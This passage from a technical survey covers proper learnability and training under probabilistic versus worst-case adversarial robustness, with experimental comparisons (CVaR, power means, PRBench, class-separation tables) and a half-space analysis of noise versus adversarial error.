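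Margin theory, which studies classifiers that must be correct by a certain distance, had already used a special case of this argument. The analyses of RERM-and-Smooth and TolRERM have the same structure, with the loss on a finite set of points as the intermediate loss. The 2023 paper also applies the lemma to tolerant learning, but it fixes the larger set and studies the smaller sets for which RERM is robust. For linear classifiers, RERM with Euclidean balls of radius 3r gives robustness at radius r. This is only an illustration, since linear classifiers with balls need no tolerance.

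### A guarantee for RERM

The most direct use of the lemma concerns RERM, the learner that fails in the worst-case setting. Take the robust loss as the strict loss, the ρ-loss as the lenient loss, and the ramp from 0 to ρ as the loss between them. For every class of finite VC dimension and every ρ > 0, RERM then satisfies

R_ρ(ĥ) ≤ inf R_U(h) + ε

with a sample size of order ((d/ρ²) · ln(1/(ρε)) + ln(1/δ))/ε². In 2022, Raman and colleagues had this result only for the realizable case. There RERM finds a hypothesis with zero robust loss on the sample, which also has zero ramp loss and therefore minimizes it. The sandwich lemma extends the result to the agnostic case.

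In the 2019 counterexample, an adversary can fool the output of RERM at many inputs, but only with perturbations that random noise rarely or never produces. The new guarantee generalizes this. With enough examples, the robust risk of ĥ can exceed the best in H by more than ε only because of inputs where ĥ mislabels at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations.

RERM does not use the noise distribution, so the guarantee holds for any distribution on the perturbation sets that does not depend on the learner's output. The 2023 paper describes the guarantee as independent of the measure, but it still needs this condition. If RERM returns a hypothesis that errs at one point near x, an adversary who knows the hypothesis can choose a noise distribution that puts all its mass on that point, which makes the ρ-loss at x equal to 1. A guarantee for all distributions at once would amount to worst-case robustness,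 which a proper learner cannot always achieve.

In 2022, Raman and colleagues also studied adversaries between these two cases. The adversary sees the example and chooses a noise distribution from a set M, and the perturbation is drawn from that distribution. The resulting loss is the ρ-loss if M has one member, and the robust loss if M contains a point mass on every perturbation. They state that, for every finite M, proper learning is possible against a benchmark with a stricter level of robustness.

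The 2023 paper also presents the linear dependence on d as an advantage over worst-case bounds. The 2026 rates of Hanneke and Shaeiri removed that advantage, so the remaining one is that RERM is proper and needs only one oracle call.

### A smaller sample size

The factor 1/(ρ−ρ′)² comes from the contraction step, and a different loss between the two levels avoids it. Let g = ρ − ρ′. For each input x, choose a finite list C(x) of perturbations such that, for every h in H, the fraction of the list that h mislabels is within g/2 of t, the probability that h mislabels a random perturbation of x. By standard VC theory, a list of order d/g² perturbations is long enough. The intermediate loss is 1 if h mislabels more than a fraction (ρ+ρ′)/2 of the list, and 0 otherwise.

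This loss lies between the other two. If t exceeds ρ, the fraction on the list exceeds ρ − g/2, which is the midpoint (ρ+ρ′)/2, so the loss is 1. Conversely, if the fraction on the list exceeds the midpoint, t exceeds ρ′. Since the loss depends only on the labels of finitely many perturbations, the loss class has VC dimension of order d · log(d/g). By the sandwich lemma, minimizing the average ρ′-loss needs only on the order of

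(d · log(d/(ρ−ρ′)) + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples. The learner is the same as before, and the lists appear only in the proof. For d = 10 and a gap of 0.01, the ramp bound multiplies d by 10,000 and a logarithm. The new bound multiplies it by the logarithm of the list's length, which is about 12, again without constants. The same method replaces L² by a logarithm of L for every Lipschitz loss with values between 0 and 1.

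The sample size a proper learner needs must depend to some extent on the gap ρ − ρ′. In the construction with a shared region, suppose the shared region fills exactly a fraction ρ′ of a ball and each small region fills slightly more than ρ − ρ′. The hypotheses then have the same losses at both levels, so the relaxed benchmark does not help. About (1−ρ′)/(ρ−ρ′) small regions fit into a ball, which is enough for a number of training points proportional to log(1/(ρ−ρ′)). For a fixed ρ′, the required sample size therefore grows at least in proportion to this logarithm.

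For RERM, the proof can replace the list with a net of order d/ρ perturbations, up to a logarithmic factor, as in the analysis of RERM-and-Smooth. The sample size becomes

(d · log(d/ρ) + log(1/δ))/ε².

Lowering ρ by a factor of 10 takes about 100 times as many examples under the ramp bound, whereas under this one each halving of ρ adds only on the order of d/ε² examples.

The improvement matters when these bounds are applied to tolerant learning. With uniform noise on the enlarged balls V(x) and ρ = (1/3) · (1+1/γ)^(−p), the guarantee for RERM and the volume-ratio lemma together give a guarantee for RERM-and-Smooth. Its sample size would be exponential in the dimension p under the ramp bound, but grows only linearly with p under the bound with nets.

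### Improper learning and other open questions

The impossibility theorem does not apply to improper learners, which can solve its example by taking the majority vote of the four hypotheses. This vote gives label 0 only to the shared intervals, so it mislabels exactly 10% of each perturbation set and has zero loss.

But majority votes are less reliable under the ρ-loss than under the robust loss. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and a ball contains three disjoint regions, each filling 5% of it. Three classifiers each mislabel a different pair of these regions, so each mislabels 10% of the ball and has zero loss. In each region, two of the three classifiers are wrong, so the vote mislabels all 15% and has loss 1. In general, a vote over classifiers that each mislabel at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations can mislabel up to a fraction 2ρ. Voting therefore naturally leads to a guarantee that compares losses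 at two values of ρ, which a proper learner can already achieve.

The same problem affects the 2026 proof of Hanneke and Shaeiri, which requires every hypothesis to be correct at the witnesses of its own training examples. For ρ > 0, a hypothesis can still err on a fraction ρ of a training example's perturbations, possibly including the witness. For ρ = 0, the realizable argument still works. The learner uses finitely many hypotheses, and each errs with probability zero on the perturbations of its own training examples, so we can choose witnesses that avoid these errors.

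For uniform noise on balls, improper learning is thus possible at ρ = 0 in the realizable case and trivial for ρ > 1/2. Between these levels, it appears to be open whether every class of finite VC dimension has an improper learner when the learner and the benchmark must meet the same ρ.

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* leaves open which classes are properly learnable under the ρ-loss. An answer would give a combinatorial quantity, like the VC dimension in ordinary learning, that is finite exactly for these classes. The paper also leaves open whether the Lipschitz losses can reduce the drop in ordinary accuracy that often accompanies robust training.

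The 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* restates the 2022 sample-complexity result in a formal proposition for thresholds ρ₀ up to 0.3. The proposition is compatible with the impossibility theorem because each result concerns a specially constructed class. In the thesis's class, the errors of every hypothesis stay within the limit, while in the impossibility proof the shared region uses up the limit before the hypotheses begin to differ.

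## Training and testing networks with random perturbations

The learning guarantees assume that the learner exactly minimizes the number of errors, but practitioners train neural networks by gradient descent on a smooth loss. This loss is usually the cross-entropy −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network misclassifies an input, another label is at least as probable as the correct one, so p is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The error rate, which the theorems are about, is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by ln 2.

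### From a quantile to a tail average

For a loss that takes many values, such as the cross-entropy, the ρ-loss is a quantile of the losses at random perturbations. The algorithm of Robey and colleagues instead minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from portfolio management that averages the loss over the worst fraction ρ of the perturbations. For the 0–1 loss, CVaR is the gradual loss min(t/ρ, 1), where t is the fraction of perturbations that cause an error.

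Suppose that 17 of 20 equally likely perturbations have a loss of 0.1 and the other three have losses of 0.5, 2 and 3. For ρ = 0.1, the quantile is 0.5, because only two of the 20 losses exceed it. The CVaR is the average of the two largest losses, 2.5. The plain average is 0.36 and the maximum is 3.

CVaR is never below the quantile, and it is the tightest upper bound that is convex in the losses. Convexity means that the CVaR of the average of two loss functions is at most the average of their CVaRs. The quantile can violate this inequality. Suppose two loss functions equal 1 on disjoint tenths of U(x) and 0 elsewhere, and let ρ = 0.1. Each has quantile 0, but their average equals 0.5 on a fifth of U(x), so its quantile is 0.5. The CVaR is 1 for each function and 0.5 for their average. The loss of a network is still not convex in its weights, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find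 the best network.

Since the cross-entropy is at least ln 2 wherever the network errs, the expected CVaR divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the probabilistic risk R_ρ. A network with a small expected CVaR on new data is therefore probabilistically robust. Whether training finds such a network has to be tested experimentally.

### The training algorithm

The algorithm uses a second formula for CVaR, as the minimum over all numbers α of

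α + E[max(ℓ − α, 0)]/ρ,

where ℓ is the loss at a random perturbation. In the example, every α from 0.5 to 2 gives the minimum of 2.5. For each batch of training images, Robey and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw M random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Adjust the image's α by gradient descent. It rises if more than a fraction ρ of the losses are at or above it, and falls if fewer are.
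3. Repeat both steps T times with new perturbations.
4. Update the network's weights using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds α, each with weight 1/(ρM).

With M = 20 and ρ = 0.1, about two perturbations per image influence the weights. Adversarial training instead searches for a single perturbation with a very high loss. It usually does this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the loss and returns it to U(x) whenever it leaves.

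Robey and colleagues used M = 20 and a step size of 1 for α. Taking more than ten inner steps brought no significant improvement. They chose ρ by cross-validation from eight values between 0.01 and 4. To their surprise, training with larger values tended to give more probabilistic robustness, even when they measured it at a small ρ. They suspect that training is unstable when ρ is small.

The printed update rule supports this suspicion. If α starts at 0, every loss is at or above it, so for ρ = 0.01 the first step moves α to 99. Each further step lowers α by only 1, and the weights do not change until α falls below some loss. For ρ = 1, α stays at 0 and the algorithm minimizes the plain average over 20 random perturbations. For ρ above 1, α becomes negative and the weights follow the same average with a smaller step. The good results for large ρ may therefore come from averaging over many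 perturbations rather than from emphasizing the worst ones.

### Power means of the loss

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had proposed the L^q norm of the loss a year earlier. At an input x, it is the power mean of the loss over the perturbations,

(E[ℓ^q])^(1/q),

for a number q ≥ 1. At q = 1 this is the plain average. As q grows, high losses dominate, and for a continuous loss the power mean approaches the maximum over the perturbations.

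If ℓ counts errors and h mislabels a fraction t of the perturbations, the power mean is t^(1/q). For t = 1%, this equals 0.01 at q = 1, 0.63 at q = 10 and 0.95 at q = 100. A large q penalizes even rare errors almost as heavily as the robust loss does.

The power mean of the error count is not a Lipschitz function of t for q > 1, because its slope is infinite at t = 0. Proper learning is nevertheless possible for every class of finite VC dimension and every finite q. If two values of t differ by at most ε^q, their power means differ by at most ε. The argument with finite lists of perturbations therefore applies with lists accurate to ε^q, and minimizing the average power mean on the sample needs on the order of

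(d · (log d + q · log(1/ε)) + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples, up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows without limit as q does, which fits the impossibility of proper learning at ρ = 0.

### Estimating a power mean

When q is large, a few rare perturbations can determine the power mean. Suppose the loss is 10 on 0.1% of the perturbations and 0.01 on the rest. For q = 100, the power mean is 9.3. A sample of 500 random perturbations has a 61% chance of including none of the high-loss ones, in which case the estimate is 0.01.

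Rice and colleagues avoid this problem with path sampling, a method from statistical physics:

1. Let t rise from 0 to q in equal steps.
2. At each t, draw a perturbation with probability density proportional to ℓ^t times the original density. This favours high losses more and more as t rises.
3. Return the geometric mean of the losses at all these perturbations.

To see why this works, let z(t) = E[ℓ^t]. The derivative of ln z(t) is the average of ln ℓ under the density used at t. Since z(0) = 1, integrating this derivative from 0 to q gives ln z(q), and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the power mean. The geometric mean of the sampled losses therefore approximates the power mean.

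Step 2 uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the perturbation as a moving particle. The gradient of the loss pushes the particle towards high losses, and the particle bounces off the boundary of U(x). Each draw takes several gradient computations. Rice and colleagues use a random walk instead for perturbations without a useful gradient.

They tested the estimates on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average losses of three networks:

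| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random perturbations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Training with random perturbations gives a lower loss than adversarial training up to q = 10, but a higher loss from q = 100 onward. For the standard network at q = 1,000, 500 random samples give an estimate of only 1.22 instead of 4.99.

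Even q = 1,000 is far from the worst case here, because each image has 3,072 pixel values. A region half as wide as U(x) in every coordinate fills only 2^(−3072) of it. If the loss were 18 there and 0 elsewhere, the power mean at q = 1,000 would be about 2.1. The power mean is much closer to the worst case for image transformations with few parameters. When Rice and colleagues used small rotations, flips, crops and changes of scale, the standard network had a power mean of 4.89 at q = 1,000, and the highest loss they found averaged 5.63.

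Rice and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to minimize these estimates of the power mean. At q = 1,000, training with path sampling reduced the power mean to 0.68, compared with 1.27 for simple random sampling with the same number of iterations. Adversarial training reached 0.19, although it is not designed to minimize the power mean. On CIFAR-10, the number of samples needed made training difficult, and the researchers left open how best to estimate a power mean during training.

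### The experiments of 2022

Robey and colleagues compared their algorithm with this method and with several forms of adversarial training. The perturbations were uniform, with a radius of 0.3 per pixel value on MNIST and 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They drew 100 perturbations of each test image and counted the image as robust at ρ = 0.01 if the network labelled at least 99 of them correctly. These are their results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common convolutional network:

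| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Robust at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Random perturbations | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| Power mean | 85.1% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

The CVaR network has the highest probabilistic robustness and nearly matches the clean accuracy of standard training, but it has no worst-case robustness. Its probabilistic robustness is 5.7 percentage points higher than that of DALE, the next-best method, although the text gives the difference as more than six. On SVHN, it leads training with random perturbations by 1.8 points. On MNIST, it leads PGD training by only 0.2 points, and its accuracy under attack is 26%, compared with 94% for PGD training.

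### Measuring robustness at one input

Nobody can evaluate a network at every point of a ball, so the fraction t of mislabelled perturbations has to come from random samples. Suppose the network labels all of n independent perturbations of x correctly. If t were above ρ, this would happen with probability below (1 − ρ)^n. To certify t ≤ ρ with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that

(1 − ρ)^n ≤ 0.05.

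For ρ = 0.01, n = 299 is enough for any network, any dimension and any noise distribution that one can sample from.

In general, the required number of samples n is about 3/ρ, because rarer errors are easier to miss in a small sample. Certifying ρ = 0.001 takes 2,995 samples, and ρ = 10⁻⁶ takes about three million. If one error is allowed, certifying ρ = 0.01 takes 473 samples. The user must fix the sample size and the number of errors allowed in advance, because adding samples until the result is good enough would invalidate the confidence level.

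Raising the confidence takes fewer additional perturbations than lowering ρ. For 10,000 test images, 1,215 error-free perturbations per image are enough for all the certificates to be correct at once with 95% confidence.

The 2022 experiments used 100 perturbations per image, which is too few for such a certificate at ρ = 0.01. Even with no errors, they certify only ρ ≈ 0.03. An image with t = 0.02, twice the permitted fraction, still has a 40% chance of passing the test, which requires at least 99 correct labels. The reported percentages are therefore estimates for the whole test set and give little information about images whose t is close to ρ.

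For very rare errors, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses multilevel splitting. This method keeps the fraction of samples closest to an error, say a tenth, and generates new samples from them by random walks that must stay at least that close. It repeats this until the samples are errors. If this takes six rounds, t is about 10⁻⁶. The estimate depends on how well the random walks explore the perturbation set, so it lacks the simple guarantee of the count above.

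Both methods require a known noise distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative risk estimator for unknown distributions.

### The benchmark of 2025

*PRBench*, which apparently first appeared under the title *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, compares 229 networks. They cover 13 training methods, seven image datasets and ten architectures, from a four-layer convolutional network to transformers with 307 million parameters. Its main conclusion is that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for probabilistic robustness, even when probabilistic robustness is the measure.

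This conclusion depends on which images are included. *PRBench* measures probabilistic robustness only among the images that a network classifies correctly without perturbation, whereas Robey and colleagues use all test images. Multiplying the *PRBench* score by the clean accuracy gives the share of all images that are both correctly classified and robust. This share equals one minus the modified risk of Bungert and colleagues, estimated on the test set. The next table shows the *PRBench* score and this share for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ρ = 0.01 and a radius of 8/255. C&W is a strong gradient-based attack.

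| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under C&W attack | Robust, among correct images | Robust, among all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 47.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 160 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 30 |
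| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 47.1% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 27 |

All adversarial methods do better than the others on correctly classified images. When all images are counted, training with uniform noise does best, and even standard training does better than PGD. The adversarially trained network keeps its correct labels more reliably, but it classifies fewer images correctly to begin with.

*PRBench* treats scoring over all images as a possible inconsistency in the code of Robey and colleagues, citing an earlier paper's rule that a misclassified image should have robustness 0. That rule is closer to a count over all images, where a misclassified image normally counts as a failure. Leaving misclassified images out of the denominator removes those failures from the score.

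CVaR does worse than in 2022 on both counts. Its share of all images falls from 88.6% to 83.2%, while the share for noise training rises from 79.2% to 89.4%. PGD training hardly changes. The two studies use the same architecture, dataset, radius and number of test perturbations, so the advantage of CVaR over simple noise appears to depend on details of training. Robey and colleagues also claimed that CVaR training needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but in *PRBench* an epoch of CVaR training takes twice as long as one of PGD training.

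AT-PR, a hybrid and the slowest method, generates several adversarial examples per image and trains on the one surrounded by the largest region of errors. KL-PGD changes only the loss that guides the search for adversarial examples. On this network, it does better than AT-PR over all images and takes a sixth of the time.

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage when the test noise differs from the training noise. At a radius of 0.12, almost four times the training radius, the PGD network correctly labels 80% of uniform perturbations, counting all perturbations of misclassified images as errors. The network trained on uniform noise labels 66% correctly. With Gaussian test noise at the same radius setting, the PGD network reaches 77% and the uniform-noise network 46%. A network trained on Gaussian noise reaches 80% on uniform test noise and 66% on Gaussian, so the choice of training noise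 matters a lot.

### Generalization in experiments and in theory

*PRBench* also measures how much robustness drops from training to test images. At the training radius, average accuracy under uniform noise falls by 4.8 points for noise training, 3.9 for CVaR and 11.4 for PGD training. These figures must be computed over all images, because adding 11.4 points to the PGD-trained network's test score on correctly classified images would give more than 100%. Accuracy under attack falls by 25 points for PGD training.

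The smaller drop for random perturbations is consistent with the learning theorems but does not test them. The theorems cover all distributions, while the experiments show only how particular networks, trained with one procedure, behave on one distribution.

*PRBench* bases its own explanation on how much a training result can change when one example changes. Its upper bound on the gap for adversarial training contains a term that does not vanish as the sample grows. It states that CVaR training avoids this term because CVaR preserves the smoothness of the underlying loss.

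This is not true in general. Let δ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the loss be 2 + wδ for a single weight w between −1 and 1. For ρ = 1/2, the CVaR is 2 + |w|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at w = 0, although both losses are smooth. In any case, comparing two upper bounds would not prove that the gaps themselves differ.

### A training method of 2026

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) derives a training method from a lower bound on the probability that a random perturbation leaves the label correct. The bound depends on the distance between two probability distributions, one concentrated near the original image and another that favours inputs with a high loss.

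Most of the bound's terms cancel, which reduces it to Markov's inequality. The probability of an error is at most the average cross-entropy under random noise divided by the smallest cross-entropy of any misclassified point, which is at least ln 2. The bound is therefore a reason to minimize the average cross-entropy under noise. This is ordinary noise training, which Zhang and colleagues do not include in their comparison.

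In practice, Zhang and colleagues use a method closer to adversarial training. It draws adversarial examples by noisy gradient steps and gives each the weight e^(−β·loss). Weights that fall steeply with the loss would recover the average under noise, but across a batch of different images they would give the difficult ones almost no weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest a small β, such as 0.001. An example with loss 5 then has 99.5% of the weight of one with loss 0, and the bound no longer describes what the algorithm minimizes.

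On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method scores 95.5% at a noise scale of 0.1, compared with 95.3% for PGD training. At a scale of 0.2, the scores are 80.6% and 77.0%. Accuracy under PGD attack falls from 45.8% to 32.5%. On CIFAR-100, the method scores 67.1% with a larger network at a scale of 0.2, compared with 59.0% for PGD training and 66.5% for the best of the other adversarial methods.

These scores can't refer to all images either, since on CIFAR-100 they reach 92% for a network with a clean accuracy of 50%. If they cover only correctly classified images, as in *PRBench*, multiplying them by clean accuracy reverses the new method's small lead at a scale of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The new method then classifies 78.8% of all perturbed images correctly, compared with 79.4% for clean logit pairing, an adversarial method from 2018.

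## What each relaxation gives up

The CIFAR-10 experiments showed that networks trained on random noise can withstand almost all noise and still fail under every gradient attack. Comparing the relaxations therefore requires a common scale, and the robust risk R_U(ĥ) at the original radius r is a suitable one. Tolerant guarantees bound this risk, but only by the best loss at a larger radius. Probabilistic guarantees bound the ρ-loss instead and may allow a robust risk of 1.

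### The cost of a larger reference radius

Tolerance weakens the error guarantee by inf R_V(h) − inf R_U(h). For a single hypothesis h, R_V(h) − R_U(h) is the probability that h's nearest error to an input is more than r but at most (1+γ)r away.

Tolerance can greatly weaken the guarantee even when the distribution has only two inputs. Let r = 1 and γ = 0.1, and let D put probability 1/2 on each of −1.05 with label 0 and 1.05 with label 1. The perturbation sets end at −0.05 and start at 0.05, so the threshold at 0 has robust risk zero. The enlarged sets, with radius 1.1, both contain the interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and any label a classifier gives there is wrong for one of the inputs. The best achievable robust risk therefore rises from 0 to 1/2. A tolerant learner may return the constant classifier 1, which is wrong at −1.05 even without a perturbation, and still meet its guarantee.

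If H contains both constant classifiers, the cost never exceeds 1/2, because the one that predicts the more common label is wrong on at most half of the inputs. Without them, the cost can reach 1. For example, it is 1 for the input 0 with label 0 if H contains only the threshold at 1.05.

Such jumps can happen at only a few radii. If H contains both constant classifiers, the best loss is at most 1/2. It never falls as the radius grows, so its rises add up to at most 1/2. After 24 successive increases of 10%, the radius is almost 10 times as large, and the loss has risen by an average of at most 2.1 percentage points per step. A user with no reason to prefer one of these radii is therefore unlikely to encounter a large jump, unless the data happen to have a gap of exactly the critical size.

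In the Gaussian model used earlier, with class centres at distance 2 from the origin, the lowest worst-case risk a linear classifier can achieve rises smoothly with the radius, from 15.9% at radius 1 to 18.4% at radius 1.1 and 50% at radius 2.

### How far apart image classes are

If inputs with different labels are always more than 2(1+γ)r apart, the enlarged balls of different classes do not overlap and some classifier has zero loss on all of them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured these distances on four image datasets using the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) added CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

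The last column of the table gives the tolerance at which the first enlarged balls touch. It is calculated from the smaller of the two distances, using an assumed radius of 0.031 for the two added datasets.

| Dataset | Radius r | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images | Largest γ without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 2.7 |
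| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 2.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.114 | 0.08 |
| STL-10 | 0.031 | 0.369 | 0.345 | 4.6 |

A tolerance of 10% gives up nothing on five of the six datasets, at least for a classifier that can have any shape. But the largest γ depends on the radius, and falls from 2.7 to 0.23 at the radius of 0.3 that Robey and colleagues used for MNIST.

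The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, which are duplicates with different labels or very noisy. The CIFAR-100 figure is doubtful. Park and colleagues report a smallest distance of 0.067 in the maximum norm but 0 in three other norms, and images at distance 0 in one norm are identical, so their distance is 0 in every norm. *OCCAM* (2024) found three duplicates with different labels among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images, so the true minimum is probably 0. It found eight among 40,000 ImageNet images and none in CIFAR-10. Identical images with different labels already force an error at radius 0, so they raise both benchmarks equally and do not add to what tolerance gives up.

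These distances are between images in a sample, and the smallest tends to fall as the sample grows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes may be closer in the underlying distribution than in the samples, but argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets.

The lowest robust loss that any classifier can reach depends more on the number of close pairs than on the smallest distance. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) compute this loss for finite datasets in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*. They connect two images if their labels differ and their perturbation sets overlap. With two classes, the lowest loss is the smallest share of images whose removal leaves no connected pair. A single connected pair raises it to 0.002% in a dataset of 50,000 images, but to 50% in the example with two inputs.

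For CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues report that the lowest loss an unrestricted classifier can reach is 0 at Euclidean radii of both 1 and 2. The second value must be rounded, since Park and colleagues found two differently labelled training images only 2.83 apart, so balls of radius 2 around them overlap. Even so, doubling the radius raises the lowest loss by almost nothing on these images.

### Why separation is not enough for a given class

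The existence proof of Yang and colleagues uses a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class. If different classes are more than 2r apart, an input that an adversary moves by r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct. Computing these distances requires the full set of inputs that D can produce, which a learner does not have, and the classifier need not belong to H.

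A small example with linear classifiers shows how much H matters. Two points with label 0 lie at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and one point with label 1 lies at (0, 2.1), all equally likely. Points with different labels are more than 10 apart, so an unrestricted classifier can withstand any radius up to 5.1. A line that separates the labels must pass between the label-1 point and the segment joining the other two, so its distance to the nearest point is at most 1.05. For r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the best linear classifier therefore has a loss of 0 at radius r and 1/3 at radius (1 + γ)r = 1.1.

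Trained networks are also far from the unrestricted optimum. According to Dai and colleagues, the best certifiably robust networks for CIFAR-10 on a public leaderboard had a loss of 0.6 at radius 1 and 0.8 at radius 2, while the lowest possible loss is about 0. If these were the best losses in H, a tolerance of γ = 1 would weaken the guarantee at radius 1 by 20 percentage points. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because certification can overestimate a network's robust loss and training may miss the best network.

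The choice of H is only part of the difficulty. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network was correct under attack on 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images but on only 44% of the test images. The network could represent a nearly robust classifier for the training set, but its robustness did not carry over to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the same distinction with a family of distributions. For each distribution, a perfectly robust classifier exists and a learner can find a linear classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy, but this does not imply that a learner can find the robust one.

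Park and colleagues go further and claim that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the images themselves. Their evidence is that giving each test image the label of its nearest training image in the maximum norm misclassifies 21% of MNIST and 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. (Their main table lists these error rates as "accuracy".) Images can lie much farther from others of their own class than from images of another class, so the nearest neighbour can have the wrong label even when the classes are separated. But the test covers only one simple classifier and does not rule out a better one.

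The distance between classes does not reliably indicate the best training radius either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) obtained the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 with training noise at less than a fifth of the level implied by that distance. On a two-dimensional dataset, the best level was about twice the implied one.

### A half-space under random noise

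A small ρ-loss does not bound the robust risk for general classifiers. Suppose all inputs on a line have label 1, r = 1, and a classifier assigns label 0 to an interval of length 0.01 once every 2 units. Every perturbation set has length 2, so uniform noise causes an error with probability 0.5%. At ρ = 0.01 the probabilistic risk is 0, yet an adversary can cause an error at every input.

These error intervals are artificial, but in high dimensions a flat boundary is enough to produce a large gap. Let the noise be uniform on a ball of radius r in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and let the boundary of a half-space lie at distance 0.05r from x. Almost every noise vector has a length close to r. Its component in any fixed direction, however, has a standard deviation of only r/√3074 ≈ 0.018r. The boundary is therefore about 2.8 standard deviations away, and the half-space misclassifies

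Φ(−2.77) ≈ 0.28%

of the noise, where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. An adversary needs only a step of just over 0.05r in the right direction, a twentieth of the typical noise length.

Moving the boundary to 0.1r reduces the noise error to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Someone who tests the classifier with random noise would need about 70 million draws to see one error, but an adversary still only has to move the input by 0.1r. For a linear classifier, the gradient gives the direction to move.

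The gap is at least as large for noise in the maximum norm, which the image experiments used, if the boundary depends on all pixels equally. If each of the 3,072 pixels changes independently by a uniform random amount between −r and r, and the half-space adds up these changes with weights of 1 or −1, the sum has a standard deviation of 32r. An adversary who changes every pixel by s can move the sum by 3072s, which is 96s/r standard deviations. A classifier that withstands 99% of the noise may therefore fail at s = 0.024r. For r = 8/255, that change is about a fifth of one brightness level out of 255.

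If the boundary instead depends on a single pixel and is 0.05r away, uniform noise crosses it 47.5% of the time, so a noise test quickly finds the weakness. Random perturbations mainly miss weaknesses that require many small, coordinated changes.

If a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of x, made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and holds whatever the shape of the decision boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise moves an input about 55σ from x, so for most noisy copies the nearest error is much closer than x. There is no matching lower limit on the distance to an error, because a classifier can have thin error regions right next to x.

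*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites several earlier proposals to use robustness to Gaussian noise as a proxy for adversarial robustness. For a half-space, the proxy works in one sense, since lower error under noise means a more distant boundary. But using it requires converting between the noise and adversarial scales, which assumes a shape for the boundary.

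### When noise robustness implies worst-case robustness

A classifier that makes few errors under noise is robust in the worst case if its errors cannot be small. Regularity is one such condition. Suppose h is regular at radius α and errs at some z in U(x). Then h errs on a whole ball of radius α that contains z, and this ball lies within r + 2α of x. Under uniform noise on the ball of radius r + 2α, the error probability is therefore at least

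(α/(r+2α))^p.

If the noise error is below this value, h is correct on all of U(x). For α = r/10 the value is 12^(−p), where p is the dimension. In the plane, 430 noise points without an error certify this with 95% confidence. In ten dimensions it takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ points, and for images the number is too large to be feasible. Linear classifiers need far fewer points, because a linear classifier that errs at a point well inside U(x) also errs on a large region beyond that point. A noise error of at most ρ rules out errors within distance r_ρ of x, but r_ρ shrinks like r/√p as the dimension grows.

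Changing the classifier removes the need for a condition on h. The volume-ratio lemma does this with a majority vote, provided that the noise error in the enlarged ball is exponentially small in the dimension. Randomized smoothing also takes a majority vote and needs only a noise error clearly below one half, but the radius it certifies is much smaller than the length of the noise.

### Randomized smoothing

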